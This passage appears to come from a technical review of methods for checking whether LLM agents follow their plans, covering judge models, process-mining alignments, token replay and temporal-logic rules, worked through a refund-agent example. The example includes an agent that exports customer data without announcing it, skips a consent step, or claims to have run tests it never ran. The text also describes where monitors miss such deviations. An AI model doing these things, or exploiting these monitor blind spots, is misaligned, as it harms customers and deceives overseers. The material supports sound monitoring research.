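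Separating the questions may not have caused all of this large improvement. Each additional judge is another chance to catch an error, and the total counts an error as caught if any judge finds it. The researchers also gave the Agent GPA judges examples of errors from the development traces, but added only the description of the agent to the single judge's prompt. In a later test on the same kind of traces, the agent-specific material raised the share of logical-consistency errors found from 57.9% to 83.6%, so some of the advantage over the single judge may come from better prompts.

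Plan-to-action fidelity depends mainly on the Plan Adherence judge. Reviewers had assigned 65 of the 281 test errors to plan adherence, and an error could belong to more than one category. The judge's own results on the test traces were as follows:

| Measure | Plan Adherence judge |
|---|---|
| Adherence errors identified | 89.2% (58 of 65) |
| Precision when identifying errors | 52.3% |
| Adherence errors located | 86.2% (56 of 65) |
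| Precision when locating errors | 62.9% |
| Scores in the same band as the human score | 86.4% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.917 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.827 |

Precision is the share of the judge's detections that were correct, so a precision of 52.3% means nearly one false alarm for every correct detection. Those false alarms may still have been real errors. The published numbers fit a total of exactly 281 cases, with 58 correct detections, 53 false alarms, 7 misses and 163 errors that the judge rightly left alone. If so, the false alarms were errors that the reviewers had filed under other headings, such as tool selection. Jia and colleagues instead suggest that the judges also found genuine errors that the original experts had missed. On either account, the precision figure does not measure how often the judge objects to a step with nothing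 wrong with it, which matters most to somebody using the judge to monitor an agent.

The judge's agreement with human scores is strong, and its correlation is the highest of the six judges in that comparison. However, Jia and colleagues define only 0 and 3 strictly. They describe 1 and 2 together as "middle scores" and merge them before measuring agreement. The 86.4% agreement therefore shows that the judge can usually distinguish complete, partial and almost no adherence, but not whether a 2 reflects better adherence than a 1.

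All these figures come from the GAIA traces, because the other two sets contained no plans for the judge to compare with the actions. The programming agent that produced TRAIL's other 31 traces works almost entirely by running Python code, and Snowflake's data-analysis agent did not log its planning steps at the time.

The adherence results therefore describe only one system, and its adherence is relatively easy to judge. Its plans are clearly labelled, and its search agent replans so often that the judge has only a few calls to compare with each plan. Adherence would be harder to judge for an agent that writes one plan and then makes a hundred calls.

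### Two rubrics for plan adherence

Oota and colleagues based their 0 to 3 rubric on the one from Agent GPA and kept the name "plan adherence". But they changed what the rubric measures, so scores from the two rubrics are not interchangeable.

In Agent GPA, a score of 3 requires the agent to complete every step fully and correctly. It may not skip, reorder or modify a step without explicit reasoning, and it must attribute any deviation to unforeseen outside causes. An agent gets a 0 if it omitted several steps, performed them out of order or replaced them with unplanned actions, and made no real attempt to explain why. The version for the GAIA agent also tells the judge to check whether each tool call after a plan adheres to that plan, so calls the plan didn't mention could lower the score.

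The rubric from Oota and colleagues mainly measures completion. The judge finds the executable units of the plan and looks for evidence that the agent completed each one. A score of 3 means the agent completed all or nearly all of the important units, 2 means most of them, 1 means only a small portion, and 0 means none in any meaningful way. Extra actions do not lower the score unless they replace a planned unit or prevent the agent from completing it. The rubric has no criterion for order, which the researchers measure separately.

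Suppose the refund agent wrote nothing to explain the skipped step, the store credit or the two unannounced calls. A literal reading of the Agent GPA rubric gives a score of 0, because the agent omitted one step and replaced another without explanation. A judge might prefer 1, since the agent did not ignore the plan entirely. Under the other rubric, the score should be 2, because the agent carried out most of the plan but left out meaningful units. The export of the customer's record would not change that score, because it did not displace anything.

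Small changes to the run would affect the two scores differently:

| Change to the refund run | Agent GPA rubric | Rubric from Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Agent completes P1 to P5, but emails before refunding and does not say why | Below 3 | 3 |
| Agent completes P1 to P5 in order and also exports the record | 3, or lower if the judge objects to the export | 3 |
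| Agent writes that the refund system is down, then issues store credit | Perhaps 1 | 2, or higher if the message counts as a new plan |

The last row depends on how each rubric treats explanations. In Agent GPA, a good reason can excuse a deviation. Oota and colleagues instead ask whether the agent explicitly revised its plan, and if it did, the judge compares later actions with the revised plan. An agent could therefore announce that it now plans to issue store credit, issue it, and get full marks for that step even if its reason for the change was poor. It would still lose marks for P3 if it never asked the customer to confirm.

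Oota and colleagues also use "adherence" for a third quantity, the share of a plan's executable units that the agent completed. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4, agents following a fixed plan completed an average of 5.17 of 5.92 units, and they report an adherence of 0.871. The refund run would score 3 out of 5, or 0.60. This share is close to plan coverage, while the 0 to 3 scores also depend on judging which units matter.

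The completion rubric is adequate for checking whether the agent did the work it promised. It does not suit an approver who is worried about what else the agent did, because an agent could complete all five steps, then export the whole customer database, and still earn a 3. The Agent GPA rubric gives the judge a reason to mention the export, but it combines order, omissions, replacements and explanations into one number, so people need the written evidence to act on a low score.

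### Judge errors and the remedies tested

Long traces are a problem for judges. Many of the TRAIL traces were too long for the judge's input, so Jia and colleagues removed repeated messages, keeping each agent's instructions and new messages. They also cite earlier evidence that judges have difficulty with traces that do fit. AgentRewardBench found that judges miss important details in long, complex traces. In TRAIL, even the strongest models reached only 11% accuracy when one model had to find, locate and classify the errors. Those models are now old for the field, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a judge has many more chances to overlook a skipped step in a long trace than in the seven calls of the refund example.

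The cited evidence also indicates that judges tend to be lenient and overestimate how often agents succeed. Both adherence prompts try to counter this. Jia and colleagues tell the judge to be critical and to count an omitted step as a failure even if the final answer did not suffer. Oota and colleagues forbid it to infer that the agent completed a step merely because the task succeeded. Such instructions can make a judge too harsh. The Execution Efficiency judge in Agent GPA was harsher than the human scorers and chose the same band as they did on only 35.6% of the test traces. The researchers suspect that it deducted points for faults unrelated to efficiency.

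A judge may also give credit for work that the agent only said it had done. For example, a programming agent's trace might contain "I have run the tests" but no command that ran them. Oota and colleagues therefore require concrete actions or observations as evidence and do not accept a mention in the agent's reasoning. Jia and colleagues used a program to rewrite their logical-consistency prompt automatically, and the new prompt included a more specific warning about code that prints a description of what a tool should do without calling the tool. A hurried reader could mistake the printed text for a real tool call. These instructions are sensible, but a judge may not follow them. Evaluators can test this by planting false claims in traces where they know what the agent did.

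Oota and colleagues also avoid having a model judge its own runs, which removes one possible source of favouritism. Gemma-4 judged the runs of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4 judged those of Gemma-4. The researchers do not pool scores from different judges, because one judge may give a 2 where another would give a 3. This makes the Gemma-4 agent's scores hard to compare with the others.

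Apart from using separate judges, the remedy with the most evidence is rewriting the prompts automatically. Jia and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt based on how well it performs. On the GAIA traces, the judge found 52.4% of plan-quality errors with a handwritten prompt and 76.2% with the rewritten one. On the programming traces, the Tool Calling judge found 70.8% of the relevant errors with the generic definition alone, 55.5% with handwritten material added, and 84.7% with the rewritten prompt. Adapting a judge to a new agent by hand can therefore make it miss more errors.

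Those percentages come from another language model, which decided whether each judge had found each error. The model was stricter than human reviewers. For the same Tool Calling prompt on the GAIA traces, human reviewers credited the judge with finding 96.9% of the errors, while the model credited it with 78.6%. Comparisons between prompts are fair as long as the same model marks them all, but the 84.7% is not comparable with a figure from human review.

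A judge can also score the same trace differently from one run to the next. Jia and colleagues scored each GAIA test trace five times with the same prompt and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They report an average alpha of 0.77 across the judges, although the six values in their detailed results average 0.82. Alpha was 0.827 for Plan Adherence and lowest for Plan Quality, at 0.628. Because these figures compare repeated runs of one model, they do not show that different judges would agree or that any of them is right.

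The Execution Efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six judges, with an alpha of 0.934, but it also disagreed most often with the human scorers about the band. It made much the same mistakes each time. Averaging more runs of such a judge would make its score more stable but not more accurate.

To improve consistency, Jia and colleagues used a second rewriting program, OpenEvolve, which favours prompts whose scores vary less from run to run. It raised alpha for Plan Quality from 0.628 to 0.814, mostly by giving the judge a more detailed rubric. On the programming traces, GEPA's rewritten prompt had helped the Tool Calling judge find more errors but lowered its alpha from 0.829 to 0.539. OpenEvolve raised it to 0.743.

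Tuning a judge only for stable scores is risky, because a judge that gave every trace a 3 would be perfectly consistent. After tuning, evaluators should compare the judge with human scores again, using traces that were not part of the tuning. It would also help to use rules instead of a judge where possible. A rule can check whether the agent called issue_refund with the right charge number, and it gives the same answer on every run. The judge is then needed only for questions that rules handle badly, such as whether store credit is an acceptable way to carry out a refund.

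## Computing the best alignment of a whole plan with a whole trace

An evaluator that judges every plan step against every tool call separately may match the same call to more than one step. In the refund example, the agent's only email, a6, carries out P5, "email a confirmation". A lenient judge might also accept it for P3, "ask the customer to confirm", because it is a message to the customer. The email would then count for both steps, although the agent never asked the customer anything.

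The evaluator could avoid this by working down the plan and giving each step the first unused call that fits, but this can produce fewer pairs. Here, it would pair P3 with a6, leaving a6 unavailable for P5. If the pairs must keep the order of both records, it also couldn't pair P4 with a5, because a5 comes before a6. Leaving P3 unpaired allows four pairs instead of three.

In a business-process example from *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces*, Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2024) divide a trace of nine events into three windows and align one window at a time. One alignment of the second window matches every event in it, but takes the process to its end, so none of the last three events can match. The total cost would be at least 4, while the best alignment of the whole trace has a cost of 2. The evaluator therefore has to choose all the pairs together.

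### Filling in the table

The usual method assigns a penalty to each kind of disagreement and looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. For two sequences, dynamic programming finds this alignment efficiently by first aligning short beginnings of both and then building on those results. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences, works this way. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) applies it to the steps of a model's written reasoning.

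Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i plan steps with the first j calls. With no calls, every step is skipped, so D(i, 0) = i. With no steps, every call is extra, so D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these three:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats step i as skipped
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats call j as an extra action
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j), which pairs step i with call j

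Here s(i, j) is 0 for a match and otherwise the penalty for a substitution. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses this recurrence to compare an agent's trace with a correct one. The penalty is 0.5 for calling the right tool with different arguments and 1 for calling a different tool. In the paper's example, the correct trace calls tool_a and then tool_b. The agent calls tool_a with the wrong argument, then an unneeded tool_c, then tool_b correctly, for a total penalty of 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5.

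For the refund example, suppose that the judge accepts P1 with a1, P2 with either a2 or a3, and P5 with a6, and that the evaluator allows no substitutions. The recurrence gives these values:

| | No calls | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 | a7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| P1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
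| P3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| P4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| P5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The cell for P5 and a6 has the same value as the cell diagonally above it, 5, because a match adds nothing. The last call, a7, matches no step and adds 1, so the total for the whole alignment is 6. Tracing the choices back from the bottom right corner recovers the pairs. P3 and P4 are skipped, and four calls are extra: a4, a5, a7 and one of the two get_charges calls.

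The table has one cell for each combination of a step and a call, plus a border, so a computer can fill it in almost no time, even for a plan of 20 steps and a trace of 500 calls. Deciding which pairs match takes far more computation if a language model has to do it.

### Moves, costs and fitness

Process mining researchers had already solved this problem for businesses that wanted to know whether their staff followed prescribed procedures. They call the comparison conformance checking. The trace comes from the log, and a process model, usually a diagram with a precise meaning, defines the permitted sequences of activities.

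Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, define an alignment as a series of moves through both records:

- A synchronous move advances the trace and the model together, because they contain the same activity.
- A log move advances only the trace. For an agent, this is an unannounced step.
- A model move advances only the model. For an agent, this is a skipped step.

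Under the standard costs, a synchronous move costs 0 and a log move or a model move costs 1. Process models can also contain silent steps, which leave no event in the log and cost 0. An alignment is optimal if no other alignment costs less. Alignments have no substitution move, so P4 and a5 in the refund example become one model move and one log move, at a total cost of 2.

A cost of 6 is hard to interpret without the lengths of the two records. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a fitness score of 1 minus the cost divided by the worst-case cost. In the worst case, nothing matches, so every step is a model move and every call is a log move. The worst-case cost for the refund example is 5 + 7 = 12, so fitness is 1 − 6/12 = 0.50. If the evaluator had grouped a2 and a3 into one unit, there would be one fewer extra action,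 and fitness would be 1 − 5/11 = 0.55.

Other formulas give the same alignment a different score. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) describes a simpler fitness, the number of synchronous moves divided by the number of all moves, which is 3/9, or 0.33, for the refund example. Elkoussy and Perez convert the cost d into a score of exp(−d), which doesn't depend on the procedure's length. One extra call lowers that score to 0.37 whether the procedure has three steps or fifty. With worst-case scaling, the same extra call would give 0.86 for three steps and 0.99 for fifty. Scores called "fitness" or "distance" can therefore be compared only when they are known to use the same formula.

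Alignments of this kind also report a step done out of order as two deviations. In the example from *Business Process Variant Analysis*, a customer should pay by card before the order is approved, but the trace has the approval first. The alignment can match only one of the two activities. It matches the payment and reports the approval twice, once as an activity that should not have happened and once as one that should have happened but did not. The same would happen if an agent emailed the customer before issuing the refund. Before reporting a skipped step, the evaluator should check whether a matching call is among the extra actions, because the agent may have done the step at the wrong time.

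### Token replay

An older technique, token replay, replays the trace one event at a time without looking for the best alignment. It uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark how far a process has got. Each step consumes a token from the place before it and produces one in the place after it. If an event's step has no token to consume, the program adds the missing one and continues. At the end, it counts the tokens that remain unused.

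The usual fitness score is ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p), where m, c, r and p are the numbers of missing, consumed, remaining and produced tokens. If P1 to P5 form a simple chain, P1 and P2 run normally with a1 and a2 when the refund trace is replayed. The second get_charges call repeats P2, so the replay has to insert a missing token. It inserts another for the email, because no token has reached P5. A simple replay ignores a4, a5 and a7, which match no step in the net. Including the tokens at the start and end, the replay consumes 5 tokens, produces 5, inserts 2 and leaves 2, so fitness is 0.60.

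That score is higher than the 0.50 from the alignment even though the behaviour is the same. The export of the customer's record does not lower the score, and one inserted token lets the replay continue past both P3 and P4. The result shows where the replay got stuck but not how many steps the agent skipped. In *Conformance checking*, a review of 37 papers, Dunzer and Matzner (2019) likewise note that alignments can express deviations at the level of single events.

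Replay is also unreliable for traces that differ greatly from the model. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) describes "token flooding", in which the program must insert many missing tokens. According to *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), places meant to hold one token can then hold several. The surplus tokens can let later steps run when they shouldn't, so some real deviations go undetected. Replay is fast, however, which matters for large business logs but probably not for most agents' plans.

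### The price of a substitution

Under the standard costs, the store credit and the refund count as unrelated, which loses useful information. The obvious correction is to let a step pair with a different action at a cost of 1, as in ordinary edit distance. *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents' planning, measures the distance between an agent's tool calls and the reference path this way.

If any step may pair with any call for a penalty of 1, the lowest total penalty for the refund example falls from 6 to 4, but every alignment with that total now labels P3 as substituted. Leaving a skipped step and an extra call unpaired adds 2 to the total, while pairing them adds 1, so the algorithm pairs them whenever the order allows, however little they have in common.

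Four alignments have a cost of 4. Two of them pair "ask the customer to confirm" with the second get_charges call, and the other two pair it with the export of the customer's record. Three of the four pair the export with either P3 or P4, so an auditor who looked only at the unpaired calls in those three would miss the export.

Changing the substitution penalty for all pairs does not help, because no single value gives the correct reading, in which the agent skipped P3 and replaced P4, a lower total penalty than the others. The lowest-penalty alignments treat both steps as substituted when the value is below 2 and both as skipped when it is above 2. At exactly 2, all these readings have the same total.

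The evaluator can fix this by allowing only pairs that a judge has accepted as different ways of pursuing the same purpose. If the only such pair is P4 with a5, the cost is 5 and P3 is again a skipped step.

| Setting | Cost | Fitness | P3 | a4 (export) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutions | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | Skipped | Unannounced |
| No substitutions, a2 and a3 grouped | 5 of 11 | 0.55 | Skipped | Unannounced |
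| Any pair may be substituted at cost 1 | 4 of 12 | 0.67 | Substituted | Unannounced in one of four cheapest alignments |
| Only P4 with a5 may be substituted at cost 1 | 5 of 12 | 0.58 | Skipped | Unannounced |

The setting with the highest fitness gives the worst account of what happened. *CostBench* would also scale the result differently, dividing the cost by the length of the longer sequence. The cost of 4 would become a distance of 4/7, or 0.57, and a similarity of 0.43 (1 − 0.57), compared with a fitness of 0.67.

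Free substitution does less harm when only the total matters, as when Elkoussy and Perez use their version as a training signal and nobody has to read the individual pairs. Free substitution is a bad choice for an auditor who wants to know which safeguards an agent dropped.

### Other cost settings

Different steps can have different costs. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat some activities as milestones and assign a high cost if they are missing. If skipping P3 had a cost of 5 and everything else stayed at 1, with no substitutions, the total cost in the refund example would be 10 out of a possible 16, and fitness would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. That might suit a shop that considers the customer's consent essential. But the higher cost would have no effect if the evaluator also allowed any pair to be substituted at a cost of 1, because the lowest-cost alignment would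 then pair P3 with an unrelated call instead of skipping it.

Costs can also reflect how much the evaluator trusts each record. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) argues that an alignment depends on confidence that the log and the model describe the real system. If the log is incomplete, the evaluator could lower the cost of a model move, though marking the step "unknown" would be clearer.

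*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* uses affine gap penalties, which penalize starting a run of unmatched items more than continuing it. This suits an agent that makes ten calls in a row to recover from one error, since those calls have a single cause. It suits the refund trace less well, because the export sits between two other calls that may also be unmatched. If they are, the export would receive the lower penalty meant for harmless retries.

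Evaluators should choose these settings before they see the scores, and publish them with the results. Otherwise they could raise the refund run's score from 0.38 to 0.67 without any change in what the agent did.

### Tied alignments

Even with sensible costs, several alignments may tie for the lowest cost. In the refund example, if only P4 and a5 can be substituted for each other, P2 can pair with either get_charges call. Both alignments have the same cost and number of extra actions, so the choice hardly matters. Ties are more serious when they change which step counts as the deviation, as they do for the export when any pair can be substituted.

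*Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) distinguishes methods that return one optimal alignment from those that return all of them. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* says one is often enough. One is enough for measuring fitness, since all optimal alignments have the same cost by definition. But it isn't safe to rely on one for claims about a particular step, or about whether agents tend to depart from their plans early or late.

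*Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studied this problem by aligning pairs of agent traces, using only the tool names, and recording how far into the run each difference occurred. It classed 47.5% of 1,586 pairs as "alignment-unidentified" because the optimal alignments did not determine a single answer. It recommends computing the lowest and highest values that any optimal alignment allows. To check the program that does this, it listed every possible alignment for 961 pairs of very short sequences and found that the lowest and highest values matched the program's. The share of unidentified pairs could be quite different when aligning a plan with a trace instead of two traces, but repeated calls to the same tool will cause ties in both cases.

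A fixed rule for breaking ties makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't show that the chosen alignment is correct. *oMeBench* (2025), a benchmark that aligns a model's account of a chemical reaction with the correct steps, selects the alignment with the highest total score and breaks ties by the highest partial score, then the fewest mismatches, and finally the fewest gaps. If tied alignments differ on whether the agent skipped a safeguard, the evaluator should report the difference or have a person read that part of the trace.

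### Any order, branches and loops

Many plans permit more than one sequence of actions. Conformance checking therefore treats the model as a set of permitted sequences and chooses the one closest to the trace. Rehse and colleagues give a process in which A comes first, B and C follow in either order, then D, and finally either E or F. Their trace is A, C, B, E. The only deviation is the missing D, because the model permits C before B and requires only one of E and F. The trace has one deviation out of a possible nine, so its fitness is 0.89.

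If the order of a group of steps does not matter, the evaluator can match them with calls one to one and ignore their positions. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tool use with text and images, does this for calls that an agent makes in the same turn. Calls without a counterpart stay unmatched, while the others still earn credit. *M^3-Bench* uses this method instead of a language-model judge partly because anyone can inspect the individual matches.

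Branches handle plans that list alternatives, such as the household plan for heating a tomato. An alignment compares the trace with each branch and keeps the closer match, so leaving out the other branch never counts as a deviation. However, the closer match may be the wrong branch. If a support agent's plan says "refund charges under $100 and refer larger ones to a manager", an agent that refunds a $500 charge matches the first branch perfectly. To catch this, the model has to include the condition, and the log has to record the amount.

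Loops let one step occur several times. If P2 said "check the charges on each order", both get_charges calls would be synchronous moves. The refund example, without substitutions, would then cost 5 out of 12, for a fitness of 0.58. Grouping the two calls also gives a cost of 5, but out of 11. Both approaches remove the same deviation, but the scores differ slightly because grouping shortens the trace.

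A model can be too permissive. For example, Dunzer and Matzner describe the "flower model", which allows any activity at any time, so every trace fits it. An agent's plan that said "use the available tools as needed" would be just as easy to follow.

Alignments are also harder to compute for permissive models. The simple table works only for a single sequence of steps. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that finding an optimal alignment is NP-complete for process trees, which combine sequences, choices, loops and parallel work, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. There is a polynomial-time method for trees in which each activity appears only once. Most agents' plans are probably short enough for this not to matter, but a trace with thousands of calls could be difficult to align.

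For long traces, Bogdanov and colleagues keep several candidate alignments from each window and estimate the remaining cost of each. Their method found the optimal alignment for over 96% of the traces in their tests, and the average cost was 0.66% above the optimum. Schwanen and van der Aalst also mention a variant for incomplete traces, which adds no cost for the part of the model after the trace ends. This variant would suit an agent that ran out of permitted calls, if the evaluator reported the unfinished steps separately.

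### Rules over traces

An evaluator can check a trace against separate rules instead of aligning it with a complete plan. Rehse and colleagues list several kinds of rules, including those that specify how often an activity may occur, which activity must follow another, and which two activities exclude each other. A trace's fitness depends on how many rules it violates. Dunzer and Matzner found that researchers rarely used rule-based models for conformance checking, while 28 of the 37 papers they examined used Petri nets.

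AgentLTL, a framework by Elkoussy and Perez, applies this approach to agents. It is based on linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. For example, G(search → F cite) means that an agent must eventually call cite after every search. The rules can also refer to the contents of calls, so a developer can require an agent to write back every file it reads, or to name only files that a tool returned.

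A program checks whether the trace satisfies each rule, without a language-model judge. The compliance score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. A rule about the order of the entire procedure has a weight of 4, rules about the order of two calls or the number of calls have a weight of 3, and a rule about taking the correct branch has a weight of 2. Rules about arguments have a weight of 1.5 for arguments stated in the prompt and 1 for an exact match of all arguments.

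Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, including loops and branches, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The prompt stated the procedure, so these were instructed plans rather than plans the agents had declared. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had names like tool_a, which kept the models from guessing what to do from the names. A program carried out each procedure correctly, and the researchers derived the rules from the resulting trace. Without any enforcement, the results were as follows:

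| Model | Compliance | Whole order correct | Call-count rules satisfied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 68.6% | 88.9% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45.0% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29.2% | 94.3% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 11.1% | 87.2% | 32.5% |
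| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 11.9% | 86.4% | 55.6% |

Order was the weakest category for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer without following the required order, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order better but answered incorrectly more than half the time. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations to models skipping calls or sending several at once when the procedure required them one after another.

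However, the order figures depend partly on how the rules are defined. The rule for the whole procedure requires every call to appear in the right sequence, so one omission among 50 calls violates it. A rule that one call must precede another also fails if either call is missing. Suppose the refund agent had skipped P3 but carried out the other four steps exactly. An evaluator might write one rule for the whole order, four for neighbouring pairs and five requiring each step once. With the weights from AgentLTL, the compliance score would be 18/31, or 0.58, because the single omission violates four rules. The alignment would count the omission once and give a fitness of 0.89.

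Extra actions have the opposite effect. The order rule allows any number of other calls between the required ones, so if the agent had carried out P1 to P5 and also exported the customer's record, it would satisfy all ten rules and score 1. An alignment would show the export as a log move even if nobody had anticipated it. The rules would catch it only if the developer had forbidden exports, or every tool that the plan does not mention.

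Rules can also miss repeated actions. AgentLTL's simplest order rule compares only the first call to each tool, so an agent that asked for confirmation, issued a refund and then issued another without asking would still satisfy "ask before refunding". If the plan contained only one refund, an alignment would leave one of the agent's two refunds unpaired.

A trace with very few actions can sometimes score well too. Elkoussy and Perez tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a procedure with one loop inside another. Its traces were very short and never carried out the nested loop, yet they averaged 0.956 for compliance. An alignment would have penalized every missing call. There were only seven such runs, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

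Rules have a clear advantage because a program can check many of them before a call runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested a setting that blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867. The share of correct answers rose by an average of only 1.9 percentage points, and it fell for five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 94.4% to 71.1%. Forcing a procedure on an agent that already gets the right answers another way can evidently disrupt it.

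An evaluator can use both rule checks and alignment. A shop might enforce the rule that no refund goes out before the customer confirms, then align the whole trace with the plan to find deviations the rules did not cover. Elkoussy and Perez used both methods to train Qwen3-4B, basing half of the reward on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer and a quarter on a low alignment cost. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. All three parts of the reward improved together during training, so one cannot tell from this result how much the alignment term contributed.

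## Counting skipped, unannounced and substituted steps

An alignment cost adds all the deviations into one total, so an evaluator has to count each kind separately to learn whether the agent did less or more than it planned.

### The counts and the rates

Suppose a plan has n steps that a trace can confirm, and the trace has m tool calls. If the agent carried out c of the steps as written, substituted another action for s of them and skipped k, then c + s + k = n. Likewise, if g of the calls carried out a planned step, r replaced one and u were unannounced, then g + r + u = m.

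In the refund example, c = 3 (P1, P2 and P5), s = 1 (P4) and k = 1 (P3). Among the calls, g = 4 (a1, a2, a3 and a6), r = 1 (a5) and u = 2 (a4 and a7). The count g is larger than c because both get_charges calls carried out P2.

The two rates are:

- coverage = c/n = 3/5 = 0.60
- announced share = g/m = 4/7 = 0.57

Coverage and announced share are close here, but they can differ widely. An agent that looked up the orders and then stopped would have a coverage of 0.20 and an announced share of 1.00. An agent that carried out the whole plan in six calls and then made 50 calls the plan did not mention would have a coverage of 1.00 and an announced share of 0.11.

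Web agents tend to take unannounced steps. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people took an average of 7.92 steps for tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, while an agent that planned everything in advance took 20.21. Even if the agent had matched every human step with a single action, only about 39% of its actions would have had a human counterpart. Some of the extra actions were trivial, such as telling itself to extract information from the screen, which people do without planning it. These figures compare the agent with people rather than with its own plan, but a plan that resembled the human route would leave just as many actions unannounced.

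The announced share also depends on how much routine work the task involves. If the customer had 20 orders instead of two, the agent would make 20 get_charges calls, and 22 of its 25 calls would carry out planned steps. The announced share would rise from 0.57 to 0.88, even though the agent would still have exported the same record without announcing it. The number of unannounced calls is therefore worth publishing next to the rate.

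Some evaluators will want a single score. The usual way to combine two rates of this kind is their harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), which stays close to the lower of the two. For the refund run it is 0.59. But consider two other agents with the same plan:

| Run | Coverage | Announced share | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out P1 to P5 in six calls, then exports four other customers' records | 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
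| Looks up the orders, fetches both charges and emails a confirmation, but never issues a refund | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.75 |

One of these agents leaked data and the other told a customer about a refund that did not exist. Both scored 0.75, so the score does not distinguish between the two failures.

### Why the agent skipped a step

A skipped step may have become unnecessary. For example, if get_orders had also returned the charges, the agent would not have needed get_charges. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a defence for language-model agents, asks a model why an agent departed from its planned sequence of tools. One permitted answer is that the agent skipped the step because it already had the information. Oota and colleagues make a similar allowance on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, by counting only the plan units that the agent still needed.

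This is fair to an agent that finds a shortcut, but someone has to decide that the step was unnecessary. The refund agent might have reasoned that a customer who complains about a double charge has already confirmed it, while the shop manager might have wanted P3 anyway to catch mistaken complaints. If the evaluator excuses P3, coverage rises from 3/5 to 3/4. It would be safer to keep such steps in the count and label them, so that readers can work out coverage either way.

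A single error can also stop the agent from carrying out several steps. Oota and colleagues point out that browser tasks often need a chain of earlier interactions, so missing one can prevent the next. A failed login, for example, might lead to five skipped steps. An evaluator who can see the dependence in the log should report one blocked step and four that followed from it.

Finally, the agent may run out of steps before it finishes the plan. Oota and colleagues gave each agent at most 24 steps in the environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-V4 with a fixed plan completed on average 1.41 of its 4.79 planned units, and only 1% of its runs completed the whole plan. These figures do not distinguish units the agent passed over from units it never reached.

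The position of a missing step usually shows whether the agent passed over it or never reached it. The refund agent emailed the customer (P5) without asking for confirmation (P3), so it passed over P3. If its budget had run out after P2, it would not have reached P3, P4 or P5. Unreached steps should still lower coverage, because the customer has no refund, but they are weak evidence that the agent would have departed from its plan.

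An incomplete log can leave the same gap as a skipped step, as *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) notes.

### What the unannounced calls did

Most plans leave out some of the calls that the task requires. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's calls with a plan and flags those that do not fit. Many of its false alarms came from calls that merely looked something up. The researchers therefore sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hostile instructions in the data they read, before running their experiment:

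| Type of tool | Number | Treatment when the plan does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's own data, such as mail or files | 44 | Allowed |
| Reads a web page, whose address can carry data out | 1 | Audited |
| Writes something or acts on the outside world | 24 | Audited |

They reason that an unwanted read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and that the system still audits that later call. An evaluator can split unannounced calls the same way, into local reads and everything else.

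The evaluator has to consider where data goes as well as whether it changes. *DRIFT* (2025), another defence for agents, has a model label each function as read, write or execute from its description. "Read" covers any function that accesses data without modifying it. The export in the refund example could easily get that label, since it doesn't change the customer's record. If the exported file leaves the shop, however, the call is closer to the web-page tool in AgentDojo.

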